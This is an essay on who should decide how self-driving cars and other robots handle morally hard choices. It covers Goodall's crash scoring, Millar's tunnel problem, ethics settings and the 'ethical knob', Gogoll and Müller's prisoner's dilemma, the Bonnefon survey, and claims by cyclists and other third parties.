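# Who should have a say when self-driving cars and other robots make morally hard choices

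## What makes a robot's choice hard, and what it means to have a say in it

Self-driving cars, delivery robots and other machines that move about on their own put people at risk, including affected third parties, who do not own, operate or use the machines that could harm them. Philosophers and engineers have argued for more than a decade about who should decide how these machines handle difficult cases. One view is that affected third parties should have a say, and perhaps the machine should too.

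A choice is morally hard when every option puts someone at risk or sets one person's interest against another's, and reasonable people disagree about what to do. Self-driving cars can face such choices on ordinary streets. For example, a driverless taxi with one passenger may come up behind a cyclist on a narrow street as a van approaches from the other direction. The taxi can pass close to the cyclist, move out and pass closer to the van, or wait until the van has gone by. Passing close endangers the cyclist, who may swerve round a pothole. Moving out shifts some of that danger to the passenger and the van driver. Waiting delays the passenger and may tempt an impatient driver behind to overtake both the taxi and the cyclist.

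### How the taxi picks a path

Nobody in the taxi weighs any of this as the van comes closer. The software tracks the cyclist and the van, predicts where each may go in the next few seconds, works out a set of paths that the taxi could follow, scores them and takes the best. An early and clear account of the scoring is Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). For each path the software has to estimate what could happen, how likely each outcome is, and how far it can rely on those estimates given the quality of the sensor data. In its most primitive form the score is

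$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

where X is the set of possible outcomes of one path, P(x|X) is the probability of outcome x if the taxi takes that path, and s(x) is a number for how severe that outcome would be. The software multiplies severity by probability, adds up the results and prefers the path with the lowest total. The probabilities are the hard part technically. Goodall placed the moral difficulty in s, because somebody has to put death, injury and damaged property on a single scale.

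The formula also adds up harm without regard to who suffers it. If passing close to the cyclist and moving out towards the van come to the same total, the formula ranks the two paths as equal, even though one puts the danger on the cyclist and the other puts it on the passenger and the van driver. Developers who think this difference matters have to write it into the software separately, and those who leave it out are in effect deciding that it doesn't matter.

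A human driver in the same situation decides in the moment, often badly. The taxi follows logic that, as Goodall stressed, programmers developed months or years before, and every other car with the same software would do the same. Its choice about one cyclist is therefore a single application of a standing policy, which is a rule or trained behaviour, fixed in advance, by which many copies of a machine treat all cases of one kind. The philosopher Frances Kamm imagined such a policy in 1996, in an example that Nyholm (2023) recalls in *Ethical Accident Algorithms for Autonomous Vehicles and the Trolley Problem*. Her self-driving ambulance needs a program that either always puts speed to the hospital first, even if this means crashing into pedestrians, or never does.

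Some developers train the policy from data instead of writing it as rules. Tesla trains a neural network on video of human driving, The Straits Times reported in *China's Baidu launches AI model simulating road environment for robotaxis*. There may be no line of code in such a system that specifies how much distance to leave beside a bicycle, because the network learns it from what the filmed drivers did. Training still determines that distance before the car goes on the road, but the distance is harder to find, and so harder to dispute, than if it were a written rule.

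### Rare collisions and constant small risks

Much of the philosophical discussion concerns crashes that the car cannot avoid. Jason Millar, who taught robot ethics at Carleton University in Ottawa, described a well-known example called the tunnel problem in Robohub's *An ethical dilemma* (2014). A self-driving car is carrying you along a single-lane mountain road towards a narrow tunnel. Just before the entrance, a child runs into the road and falls in the lane. The car can hit and kill the child, or swerve into the wall beside the tunnel and kill you. Millar asked who should make that choice, and thought that in many such cases it should be the person in the car rather than the designer. The case is related to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one.

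Goodall's example is less tidy and probably more realistic. An automated car is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. Driving off the bridge guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle. Hitting the bus head-on causes a moderate crash that involves both vehicles. The car can also try to squeeze past, which ends well if the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely, and very badly if it doesn't. The car must choose using only estimates, and the options differ in who gets hurt as well as how badly.

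Many engineers think all this is irrelevant. David Twohig, a former department head at Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, made this objection in remarks published in 2026 in Caradisiac's *Les voitures autonomes ne choisiront jamais qui doit vivre et mourir*. He said that journalists and philosophers discuss trolley cases but engineers do not, because they design the car never to get into one. Unlike a human driver, it should never react too late. Volvo Autonomous Solutions, a maker of driverless vehicles, also disputes the premise.

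The engineers are surely right that dilemmas like the tunnel problem are rare. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California over 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or about one every 166,000 miles, according to the state data in Hubbard's *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (2026). Even that rate overstates how often such dilemmas arise, because the state counts any contact, however minor, including scraped bumpers.

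Even a well-designed car can face a morally hard choice. Goodall gives the example of a car waiting at a traffic signal, with queued vehicles on every side, as a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Perfect sensors and instant reactions would not let the car escape. People have also died in real crashes, whether or not those crashes resembled the trolley cases philosophers discuss. In 2018 an experimental Uber car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a street in Tempe, Arizona. Nyholm, who recounts her death, thinks comparing real crashes with trolley cases is useful even where the comparison fails, because working out how they differ is a good way to learn what matters in real crashes. Nassim JafariNaimi, one of the critics he discusses, is more doubtful, because real situations are uncertain and have long-lasting consequences, so a principle that solves the simplified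 case may not help on the road.

The engineers' objection doesn't apply to the cyclist's case, so that dispute doesn't need to be settled here. The taxi behind her has to choose how much room to leave even when no crash is imminent, and whatever it does will shift a little risk from one person to another. Avoiding trolley cases depends on the same kind of choice, because a car that never reacts too late has to drive slowly enough and stay far enough back, which delays other people. Developers can't rule out all risk to others either. Goodall observed that a car absolutely forbidden to let anyone come to harm might not leave the driveway.

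Goodall seems to have thought that the moral trouble started only where injury was unavoidable. If the car can avoid a crash, he wrote, it selects the safest path and proceeds. But on the narrow street, the safest path for the cyclist may not be the safest for the passenger in the back seat, so someone has to specify whom the path should be safest for. The risk involved in one pass is tiny, but the policy governs every pass that every car in the fleet makes, and in September 2026 Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California alone.

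### Who decides at present

Driverless taxis have spread quickly. Waymo operates in 15 American cities, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026). It gives more than 500,000 paid rides a week, up from about 50,000 in May 2024, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. It had roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, and Stumpf's *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* cites a report that the company wants five times as many within 14 months.

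China has several large fleets of its own. The business site 虎嗅网 reported in *小马智行* (2026) that Pony.ai had 2,768 robotaxis at the end of September and WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July. It also reported that Apollo Go, a service of the search company Baidu, was in 30 cities. Waymo, Pony.ai and WeRide together have more than 8,500 vehicles, not counting Apollo Go, China's largest operator. The investment bank Goldman Sachs had put the world's commercial fleet at about 7,000 for 2025, according to Global Times' *Chinese companies gear up to shape a global ecosystem*.

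Hubbard calculated from Californian data that Waymo's cars had no rider aboard for 47.9 per cent of the miles they drove there in the third quarter of 2026. On those miles, the only people the cars could injure were third parties outside them.

Developers hold most of the power over a robot's hard choices. In June 2026, for example, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 robotaxis after several had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*). In its recall filing, as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026), the company attributed the fault to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failure to recognise the zone, or both. This wording suggests that the cars ranked dangers, although driving into a closed lane is not itself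 a hard choice, since nobody defends it. The remedy was a software update for the fleet. A wrong ranking put people working in the construction zones at risk.

The company that develops the driving technology may not be the one that runs the cars. According to the Global Times, a planned service in Manchester has Pony.ai supplying the technology, Verne managing the fleet and Uber bringing in the passengers. Verne can presumably decide how many taxis to send out on a wet evening, but Pony.ai would still decide how much room the cars leave when passing a bicycle.

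Regulators decide where the cars may go. On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways, after three of its cars entered an active construction closure and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic. The ban stands until the company shows that it has corrected the fault. Waymo continues on surface streets, where its taxis meet cyclists, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). California's Public Utilities Commission had approved a much larger territory in August. In late October Waymo announced that it would add nearly 250 square miles across five areas, three of them in California, within a week, as Lambert reported in *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (2026). People who cycle in the new areas became affected third parties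 without doing anything, and none of these decisions sets how much room a taxi must leave them.

Remote staff are the last to get involved. Waymo's cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in California in the third quarter, about four for every hundred rides. Staff can help a taxi that has stopped behind a parked lorry and cannot determine how to proceed. But the pass itself takes a few seconds and would be over before anyone had looked at the screen.

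### Four candidates for the decision

This mixture developed without anyone choosing it as a whole. Philosophers have considered four candidates for who *should* decide: the machine's makers, its users, the public acting collectively, and other machines built for the purpose.

The makers understand the system and can change it, but their skill gives them no special authority over whose safety comes first, and their customer is the passenger. Users have a claim because their own safety is partly at issue, but so is the cyclist's. In a taxi, the user is also an odd person to put in charge. They are there for ten minutes and may be thirteen years old, since Waymo now takes teenagers on accounts linked to a parent's. For nearly half its miles, the taxi has no passenger.

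Of the four options, only a collective decision, by law or by some kind of poll, automatically gives the cyclist a say. But somebody has to determine whom to ask and what to do when the answers show no clear trend. Legislation is also slow, while developers change their software often. A machine built to make moral decisions for other machines might be more consistent than any committee, but someone has to build and instruct it. The decision then returns to its makers if they instruct it, or to users if it learns from what they do.

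No candidate is good enough to make every decision, so the reasonable course is to match the decider to the machine, the situation and the kind of decision. A passenger can choose between a brisk ride and a gentle one. How much room the car leaves when passing a bicycle is a different kind of decision, because most of the risk falls on someone outside the car.

### Six ways of having a say

People other than the decider can have a say in at least six ways, which differ a good deal in what they give those people. The taxi cases in the table are invented.

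| Way of having a say | What it is | On the narrow street |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | A choice of how the vehicle ranks people's safety. In a personal ethics setting the owner or passenger makes it; in a mandatory ethics setting a public authority prescribes one ranking for all vehicles. | Before setting off, the passenger selects "extra room for cyclists" on the screen. |
| Weight | The importance that the software gives to one person's risk relative to another's. | The software counts a risk to the cyclist more heavily than an equal risk to the passenger, who has a car body around him. |
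| Vote | A recorded preference that a stated rule combines with others to fix the standing policy. | Residents, the cyclist among them, each name the gap they want, and the city adopts the middle answer. |
| Representative | A person or body with authority to speak for affected third parties, and answerable to them. | A delegate whom local cyclists elected argues for a wider gap while the developer is drafting the policy. |
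| Veto | A power to stop or forbid a robot's conduct without having to persuade its owner. | A street safety board forbids driverless taxis to overtake cyclists on that street, and the operator has to comply. |
| Machine discretion | Room for the machine to reach its own judgement, including refusing its owner's order. | The passenger orders the taxi to pass at once, and it stays behind the cyclist. |

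The entries in the table differ in kind, not just in how much influence they give. A weight means that somebody considers the cyclist. Her risk counts in the sum, perhaps heavily, but a developer can arrange this without consulting any cyclists. Being heard means that whoever decides has to take in what she or her representative says, but may still decide against her. She has a share in deciding only if a rule lets her input change the result, whether or not the developer likes it. A vote gives her that share, though a very small one if thousands of people vote.

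A representative has a say if the post carries a vote on the policy, but not if it carries only a chance to speak at a meeting. A personal ethics setting lets the passenger decide, so the cyclist has to rely on the passenger being considerate. A mandatory setting binds everybody, but the authority may or may not have consulted anyone before prescribing it. The board's veto is strong but narrow, because the board can use it to keep the taxi behind the cyclist but not to choose how much room the taxi leaves on a street where overtaking is allowed. Machine discretion gives the cyclist no part in the decision, although she benefits if the machine's judgement happens to favour her.

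All six also differ from a stake, which is what a party stands to lose or gain from the outcome. The cyclist has the largest stake on the street because her body is next to the moving car, but she has no say in how much room it leaves her. The developer has a stake, in money and reputation, and also controls the policy. A remote worker may have some say and hardly any stake. Either can change without the other. For example, a law that made the developer pay heavily for every injured cyclist would give it a strong reason to leave more room, but the cyclist would still have no part in deciding how much.

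## The owner's claim to decide

The owner or passenger of a self-driving car has an obvious claim to decide how it handles hard cases, because the owner paid for the car and the passenger may die in it. In 2014, Jason Millar argued for the passenger's claim using the tunnel problem, in which the car must either hit a child or kill the person inside.

### Millar's comparison with medicine

Millar argued on Robohub that the tunnel case, which designers see as a design problem, is an end-of-life decision for the passenger. Medicine normally leaves such decisions to the patient. A patient with cancer decides whether to have chemotherapy, and a dying patient decides whether staff should try to restart her heart. Doctors may think the choice is mistaken, but they accommodate it within reason, because treating someone without her consent is paternalistic and takes away her autonomy. Designers who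 fix the outcome of the tunnel case in advance do the same to every future passenger, which Millar called "paternalism by design".

The argument also depends on the tunnel problem having no right answer, since otherwise designers could look for that answer and build it into the car. Millar thought that a rule of always hitting the child and a rule of always killing the passenger would both be arbitrary. A very old driver might choose to die to save the child, and a devoted animal lover might choose to hit the wall even to spare a deer. Millar considered these reasonable choices that a designer should not overrule.

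Millar did not want cars to consult their users about everything. Hospital staff ask for explicit consent when a decision is serious enough and assume it otherwise, and he wanted designers to apply a similar test. But he judged seriousness from the user's point of view. A few centimetres' difference in the gap between the taxi on the narrow street and a bicycle would hardly be serious for the passenger, but it might be for the cyclist.

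Roger Crisp, replying on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, questioned whether the tunnel problem really lacks a right answer. Millar himself thought it absurd to let someone choose a program that swerves only to avoid males, and Crisp asked why personal convictions should count within some range but not outside it. He found it simpler to suppose that one answer in the range is right and nobody knows which. That uncertainty could still be a reason to let individuals choose, but Crisp also sketched an argument against doing so. Some people will say that a driver who carries on and kills the child has killed unjustly, while few will say that a driver who swerves and dies has done wrong. A driver who wants to minimise her chance of acting wrongly should therefore swerve, and other things being equal, so should the car. One reader objected that people approve of the swerve because the driver volunteers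 for it, and would not approve of a car that forced it on her.

A different and stronger objection to the comparison with medicine is that a patient who refuses chemotherapy risks her own life, while a passenger who sets the car to stay in its lane decides that a child will die. Another reader of the blog suggested a closer medical parallel, in which doctors let one of two patients who need the same organ decide who gets it, and no hospital would call that respect for autonomy.

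The medical comparison supports part of Millar's position. A passenger who would rather die than kill a child is giving up something of her own, much as a patient does who declines treatment, and a designer would need a good reason to override her. But the comparison doesn't support a passenger who would rather kill the child than die. Thoma (2022), in *Risk Imposition by Artificial Agents*, points out that imposing a choice on someone is paternalistic only if the choice was legitimately hers to begin with. Calling the designer's decision paternalistic therefore can't show that the decision belongs to the passenger, because it already assumes that it does.

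### What Robohub's readers thought

In June 2014 the Open Roboethics initiative, a think tank on the ethics of robotics, put Millar's question to Robohub's readers in *Reader poll* (2014), which was open to anyone who came across it. Robohub's *If death by autonomous car is unavoidable, who should die?* (2014) reports that 44 per cent of respondents wanted the passenger to determine how the car responds in the tunnel, 33 per cent chose lawmakers and 12 per cent chose manufacturers or designers. These groups account for 89 per cent of the answers, and no other candidate, such as the child's parents or pedestrians, appears in the written results.

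We can't learn much about the public from these figures. A little over 110 people answered, 93 of them men and 20 women, and 43 per cent were between 25 and 34. All were visitors to a robotics website who chose to respond. They also had to imagine themselves in the car ("You are the only passenger"), but not as the child or the child's mother. Given this, it is perhaps more surprising that 36 per cent wanted the car to swerve and kill them.

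Robohub's *My (autonomous) car, my safety* (2014) reported that, among people who thought the passenger should decide, 55 per cent appealed to the freedom to make life-and-death decisions, 12 per cent said that passengers are the people most affected, and 10 per cent appealed to ownership. The last two groups contained about half a dozen people each. The child, however, is affected at least as much as the passenger. The ownership argument also differs from Millar's, which depends on whose life is at risk and would apply equally to someone in a borrowed car. Respondents who preferred lawmakers mostly wanted someone impartial or democratically legitimate, or wanted one consistent rule for all cars.

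### The ethical knob

In *The Ethical Knob*, the Bologna legal scholars Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) imagined a dial that lets the passenger choose among three modes. In altruistic mode the car sacrifices its passenger to save other people, and in egoistic mode it does the reverse. In impartial mode the car counts every life equally and minimises the number of deaths, settling ties by a default or a random choice. The passenger could change the setting before each journey, for instance because a child was on board.

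Three positions are enough only if the car knows who will die on each path. Since it has only probabilities, Contissa and colleagues let the knob turn continuously. Its position x, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the passenger's life, and 1 − x is the weight of a third party's. If swerving would kill the passenger with probability p, and going straight would kill the third party with probability q, the car compares

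$$D_{\text{swerve}} = x\,p \qquad\text{and}\qquad D_{\text{straight}} = (1-x)\,q$$

and takes the path with the lower figure. This is Goodall's sum of severity times probability, except that the severity of a death now depends on whose death it is.

In their example, the passenger sets x at 0.6, which values his own life one and a half times as much as a third party's. Swerving has a 0.5 probability of killing him, and going straight has a 0.9 probability of killing the third party. Multiplying each probability by the weight given to the life at risk, 0.6 for the passenger and 0.4 for the third party, gives 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, so the car swerves. If the third party's risk falls to 0.7, the figure for going straight drops to 0.28 and the car goes straight, although an impartial car would still swerve.

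The same arithmetic applies to the small risks of the narrow street. Ignoring the van driver for now, suppose that passing close gives the cyclist a three-in-a-million chance of dying, and moving out gives the passenger a one-in-a-million chance (these numbers are invented). An impartial taxi moves out. If the passenger values his own life at more than three times hers, the taxi passes close. The design has a gap once the van driver is included. The knob only sets how much the passenger's life counts relative to the lives of people outside the car, so no setting determines how to divide the risk between the cyclist and the van driver.

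Contissa and colleagues were mainly interested in the law. A human driver who stays on course to save her own life can often plead necessity, a defence for people who do proportionate harm to escape a serious danger that they didn't create and couldn't otherwise avoid. A programmer isn't in danger, and courts disagree about whether someone may plead necessity on behalf of others. Contissa and colleagues doubted that any legal system would excuse a company for programming a car to kill several pedestrians rather than its one passenger. With the knob, the passenger makes the choice, and because her own life is at stake, the defence might work again. She could escape punishment but might still owe compensation, and an insurer would presumably charge more for an egoistic setting. The manufacturer would generally have no more liability than the maker of an ordinary car.

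The legal argument is weaker than it looks. Necessity excuses people who face a present danger, and a passenger who sets the knob before a trip faces none. The law's leniency towards a frightened driver after the event is also a poor reason to let people plan such choices calmly beforehand. Contissa and colleagues saw part of this problem when they described a passenger who values his life 99 times as much as a stranger's. His car would kill a pedestrian for certain to spare him a 2 per cent risk of death. They doubted that necessity could cover this, and thought that legislators or courts would have to decide how much selfishness to allow. A manufacturer whose knob allowed an illegal setting would share the liability. But if a public authority sets the limits, the passenger chooses only within them.

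### Why every owner turns selfish

Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller objected that personal ethics settings would be bad even for the people who chose them. According to Bracanović's *No Ethics Settings for Autonomous Vehicles*, they argued that drivers who would prefer a world of impartial cars would see selfish drivers taking advantage of them and eventually switch to selfish settings themselves. The result would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each driver does better by choosing selfish settings whatever the others do, but everyone ends up worse off than if all had chosen impartial ones.

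The table shows how this works, using invented units of risk. In each cell, the first number is the risk to owner A and the second is the risk to owner B.

| | B's car is impartial | B's car is selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **A's car is impartial** | 2, 2 | 4, 1 |
| **A's car is selfish** | 1, 4 | 3, 3 |

If B's car is impartial, A can lower her own risk from 2 to 1 by making hers selfish. If B's car is selfish, A can lower her risk from 4 to 3 in the same way. She therefore does better with a selfish car whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both choose selfish cars and face a risk of 3, when they would have faced 2 with impartial ones. Neither can fix this alone, because an owner who switches back to impartial on her own raises her risk to 4.

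*Autonomous cars* (Pan, 2022), a set of slides about Gogoll and Müller's paper, outlines their example. Three people travel in two cars, and each person is equally likely to be in either car. Under a mandatory setting that minimises harm, one person dies in a dilemma. Under selfish settings, the expected number of deaths is 1.5. That figure follows if one car holds two people and the other holds one, either car is equally likely to be the one that decides, and the deciding car saves its own occupants by killing those in the other. One person dies if the fuller car decides, and two die if the emptier car does. Selfish settings therefore raise an individual's chance of dying from one in three to one in two.

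Their remedy was for the government to require manufacturers to use a single ethics setting with the maxim "Minimize the harm for all people affected!" Unlike the charge of paternalism, this argument doesn't depend on who has the right to choose. Each owner can accept the mandatory setting out of self-interest, as long as everyone else must accept it too.

But the table leaves out people on foot. They have no setting to change, so they can't defect or offer to cooperate in return for better treatment. Owners A and B could escape their dilemma by agreeing that their cars will protect each other's occupants and push the remaining risk onto pedestrians and cyclists. Both owners would be better off, and the game gives no reason to reject the bargain. Gogoll and Müller's maxim rules it out because the maxim covers everyone affected. Anyone who drives on some days and walks on others has a selfish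 reason to want that wider rule. A commuter who never walks has much less reason to want it, and a person who can't afford a car has nothing to offer the owners in exchange for protection.

The market could produce a similar result without any agreement. Bracanović quotes a 2019 example by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan, in which two companies sell cars that each eliminate 80 per cent of road deaths. One company's cars split the remaining deaths equally between passengers and pedestrians, so for every hundred people who died before, ten passengers and ten pedestrians still die. The other company's cars split them nine to one in favour of passengers, so two passengers and eighteen pedestrians die. Buyers would prefer the second company's cars, which would be no less safe overall.

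### What people say they would buy

Surveys give some support to the game theorist's assumption that owners are selfish. Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015) ran six online surveys between June and November 2015 for *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, which the journal Science published the following year. They recruited American residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, gave each 25 cents and excluded those who failed a simple attention check. The six samples ranged from 182 to 451 people and totaled 1,928.

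In the first survey, 76 per cent of respondents thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. Asked to rate the most moral way to program cars on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise casualties), they gave a median answer of 85. Approval depended heavily on how many pedestrians the sacrifice would save. When it would save only one, as in the tunnel, average approval in the second survey was 23 per cent.

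People answered differently when the car would be their own. In the third survey, respondents imagined riding with a family member and rated how likely they would be to buy each kind of car. The median was 50 for a car that protected its passengers and 19 for one that would sacrifice them to save more people. In the fourth survey, respondents divided 100 points among algorithms. The algorithm that killed its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for its morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for use in a car respondents would buy.

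This pattern fits Gogoll and Müller's argument and seems to justify regulation, but the respondents didn't want that either. In the fifth survey, average support for legally enforcing the sacrifice stayed below the midpoint of the scale in every scenario. In the sixth, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues concluded that if these cars prevent many crashes, a law that makes them impartial could cause more deaths by putting buyers off than it prevents in the rare dilemmas.

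That conclusion needs some caution because the respondents were rating imaginary purchases of a product that hardly anyone had used, and the scenarios left out uncertainty about who would die. Bonnefon and colleagues said that the gap between 59 and 21 reflected opinion at the very start of a new issue and might not last. They also measured reluctance to buy, which matters less if most people come to use self-driving cars as taxis. Pedestrians appear in the surveys as people to save, and the researchers asked respondents what they would buy as passengers but not what they would accept from cars when on foot.

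### No setting, or a limited one

Bracanović would rather have no ethics settings at all, meaning that cars should contain no rule for choosing one human life over another. He rejects personal settings because he expects most of them to be selfish. He argues that a car that kills bystanders to save its passenger treats the bystanders merely as a means, in Kant's phrase, since nobody could suppose that they had consented. Selfish settings also fail by utilitarian standards, because they are partial and would increase the number of deaths.

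He finds the mandatory setting no better, because it takes an important moral decision away from the individual and still uses the person it sacrifices as a means, now on the state's behalf. He adds that utilitarians should dislike it too. Most of them would not let doctors kill one healthy hospital visitor to give his organs to five dying patients, partly because everyone would then be afraid of hospitals. He thinks a car that kills whoever happens to be outnumbered would spread a similar fear, and far more people use roads than visit hospitals. He argues by analogy and offers no evidence about how people would feel. They might equally be less anxious on safer roads, an objection he considers but does not really answer.

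Bracanović admits that a mandatory setting would save the most lives, followed by cars without settings and then selfish cars. He thinks avoiding the moral damage justifies the additional deaths. His position is consistent for crashes in which somebody must die, but it offers very little on the narrow street, because even a taxi with no rule about whose life matters more divides the risk through how much room it leaves beside the bicycle.

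Formosa (2022), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Ethical Settings*, argues for a middle course of mandated default settings and limited user control. He draws on research into choice architecture, or how the arrangement of options influences what people pick. Defaults are a large part of that influence because many people never change them. On the narrow street, such a scheme might set a default gap of 1.5 metres that the passenger could widen to two metres but not reduce (the figures are invented). The minimum would remove the selfish option that causes the prisoner's dilemma, but the passenger could still choose to take on more risk for others' sake, which is the part of Millar's case that the medical analogy supports.

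A fixed minimum with some freedom above it is probably the most workable way to leave users a choice. But even a generous passenger's choice can put other people at risk, since a taxi that gives the cyclist another half-metre moves half a metre closer to the van. And an authority still has to set the default and the limits, which is the hardest part of the decision.

### One driver's choice and a hundred thousand

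The dispute over settings is partly about whom the car acts for. Millar (2015), in *Technology as Moral Proxy*, introduced the idea of a moral proxy, a machine regarded as deciding on behalf of some human or group of humans. Thoma asks which humans those should be. She distinguishes low-level agents, such as the individual user or the driver whom the machine replaces, from high-level agents, such as designers and regulators, who control the behaviour of many machines at once. Her chapter argues that when outcomes are uncertain, a good decision looks different to the two kinds of agent.

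In her main driving example, a self-driving car approaches a person stumbling at the roadside while another car with two people in it comes up in the next lane. If the self-driving car stays in its lane, it has a 0.3 per cent chance of killing the pedestrian. If it changes lanes, it has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing a crash that kills both people in the other car. Its passenger is safe either way. The expected number of deaths is 0.003 for staying and 0.002 for changing lanes.

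A risk-neutral car would change lanes because that minimizes the expected number of deaths. Thoma thinks many people would stay in their lane, even after reflection, because they want to rule out killing two people. She finds this kind of caution neither irrational nor immoral. If the car is a proxy for its user, it should be able to reflect the user's caution, perhaps through a risk setting alongside the ethics setting.

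Suppose a designer decides 100,000 such cases at once, each independent of the others. About 300 people die if every car stays in its lane, compared with about 200 if every car changes lanes. Changing lanes has only about a 0.7 per cent chance of causing more than 250 deaths, while staying in lane, the cautious policy, has roughly a 0.1 per cent chance of causing fewer than 250. The policy that seemed prudent for one car therefore almost certainly kills more people across the fleet, and Thoma concludes that a high-level agent should choose risk neutrality.

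Coordination can't resolve this conflict the way it resolves a prisoner's dilemma. One car's choice doesn't affect the danger another car faces, so a cautious user gains nothing for herself by agreeing to a common rule. If designers follow users' attitudes, they knowingly accept more deaths. If they don't, users will ride in cars that make decisions they would have refused to make themselves, and may feel responsible afterwards. Thoma leaves the choice open, but she thinks respect for reasonable disagreement is a reason to let the user decide, while the total number of deaths is a reason to let the designer or regulator decide.

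This scheme has no level for affected third parties, even though they are the only people in danger in the lane-changing case. If the car acts as the user's proxy, her attitude to risk determines what happens to three strangers while she herself is safe. If it acts as a regulator's proxy, the strangers have a say only to the extent that the regulator represents them.

The pedestrian wants the car to change lanes, which removes her risk entirely, and the two people in the other car want it to stay, so the three strangers wouldn't see the decision as one between caution and neutrality either. A policy of changing lanes causes 200 deaths, all among people in other cars, while a policy of staying causes 300, all among pedestrians. Thoma sets aside the question of how fairly a policy distributes risk. If each person were equally likely to be any of the three, changing lanes would be better for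 everyone, since it lowers the average risk from 0.1 per cent to about 0.07 per cent. But real people aren't spread so evenly between pavements and cars, so a policy with fewer deaths may still need a justification that the people who bear its risks could accept.

### Driving styles and taxis

Fossa, who studies the ethics of driving automation, observes that the literature on users' autonomy has mostly dealt with crash algorithms. But drivers can already select a driving style. In October 2025 Tesla added a profile called Mad Max to its driver-assistance software, which a human must supervise. With this profile, the car drives faster and changes lanes more often than with the others. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American road safety regulator, asked Tesla for more information.

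An owner's choice of driving style may be only a matter of comfort when the car brakes or corners on an empty road, but speed and lane changes also affect people outside the car. One of the readers who answered Crisp in 2014 imagined that manufacturers found they could prevent almost all collisions with pedestrians and cyclists by driving at 80 per cent of the speed limit, which would make journeys 25 per cent longer. Should owners be able to override the restriction if the car still stays within the legal limit? The reader expected that most owners would override it, because drivers already take such risks to save time. Their choice would determine how much danger other people face on every trip, even though the owner picks no victim and may never think of the choice as moral.

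In a driverless taxi, the owner and the passenger are different people. "My car, my decision" would give the choice to the company that owns the fleet, while Millar's argument would give it to the passenger, whose life is at risk. The company could let each passenger turn a knob at the start of the ride, but how well the taxi protected the cyclist would then depend on who had booked it. And when the taxi drives empty, as Waymo's cars often do, there is no passenger whose life must be weighed against the cyclist's.

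## The argument that affected people are owed a say

A passenger's right to decide about her own body gives her no authority over the cyclist's, so the cyclist may have her own claim to a say. Residents of Chandler, Arizona, made such a claim in 2018, when Waymo was testing driverless taxis on their streets. Some threw rocks at the cars, slashed their tyres and waved guns. One car had nearly hit the ten-year-old son of a man named O'Polka, whose wife complained in an interview, "They didn't ask us if we wanted to be part of their beta test." In *Dominating Risk Impositions*, Maheshwari and Nyholm (2022) argue that the company wronged people like the O'Polkas even though its cars never injured them.

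The residents' complaint can be written as an argument:

1. The standing policy of a robot fleet imposes a risk of serious harm on people who did not agree to it.
2. People who live under such a policy have a claim to a part in setting it.
3. The owner's choice, the maker's choice and the market do not give them that part.
4. They therefore have a claim to some further channel.

The conclusion allows for different ways of having a say, such as a ballot or a seat on a committee. The most disputed step in the argument is from bearing a risk to having a claim to take part in the decision.

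### What a safe pass does to the cyclist

The taxi almost always passes the cyclist without hurting her, and she may not notice that she was in more danger for a couple of seconds. One could argue that nothing has happened to her. On that view, only the rare cyclist whom a taxi hits has a complaint, and the risk that the policy imposes on all the others hardly matters.

Philosophers disagree about whether risk alone can give someone a complaint. Placani, in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, argues that risking harm to someone can both wrong and harm her. The claim covers risks imposed intentionally and without consent, which are wrong when the balance of reasons is against imposing them. Maheshwari (2021), in *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm*, distinguishes two versions of the idea that risk is itself a harm. In one, risk makes a person's life go worse directly, by frustrating her preferences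 or setting back her interest in autonomy. In the other, it does so only through its effects, as when a frightened father stops letting his son play outside. Bowen (2022), in *‘But You Could Have Hurt Me!’*, replies that risk is harmful in a small range of cases at most, so if it matters morally, it must be for some other reason.

The cyclist can still have a claim even if Bowen is right. She has to show only that the company needed a good reason to expose her to danger, not that a safe pass injured her. Placani's test also depends on reasons. The company probably doesn't wrong the cyclist if its taxi leaves her plenty of room, but it may well wrong her if the taxi squeezes past to save its passenger four seconds. The developer doesn't want to endanger anyone, but it adopts the policy deliberately, knowing that it carries some risk.

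The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson has worked out what would count as a good enough reason. In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), he starts from a prima facie right not to be exposed to risk by others, meaning a right that holds unless something overrides it. The right can't be absolute, because then nobody could drive in a town where other people live. We also can't cancel it below some low probability of harm. Hansson takes this point from Robert Nozick, who observed that people who believe in rights think stealing even a pin violates them. Because they have no principled way to ignore very small harms, they also have no principled way to choose a probability below which a risk stops counting.

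Requiring everyone's actual consent doesn't work either. It would give each resident a veto over every car in town, and each driver a veto over the neighbour's coal fire. Hansson thought this would produce "a society of stalemates". The O'Polkas' lack of consent is therefore not enough to make the tests wrong, and any say they are owed can't include a power for each of them to stop the fleet alone.

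### The bargain between road users

People often defend traffic by saying that road users accept some danger in return for being able to travel. Hansson developed this idea through a series of rules, each correcting a fault in the one before.
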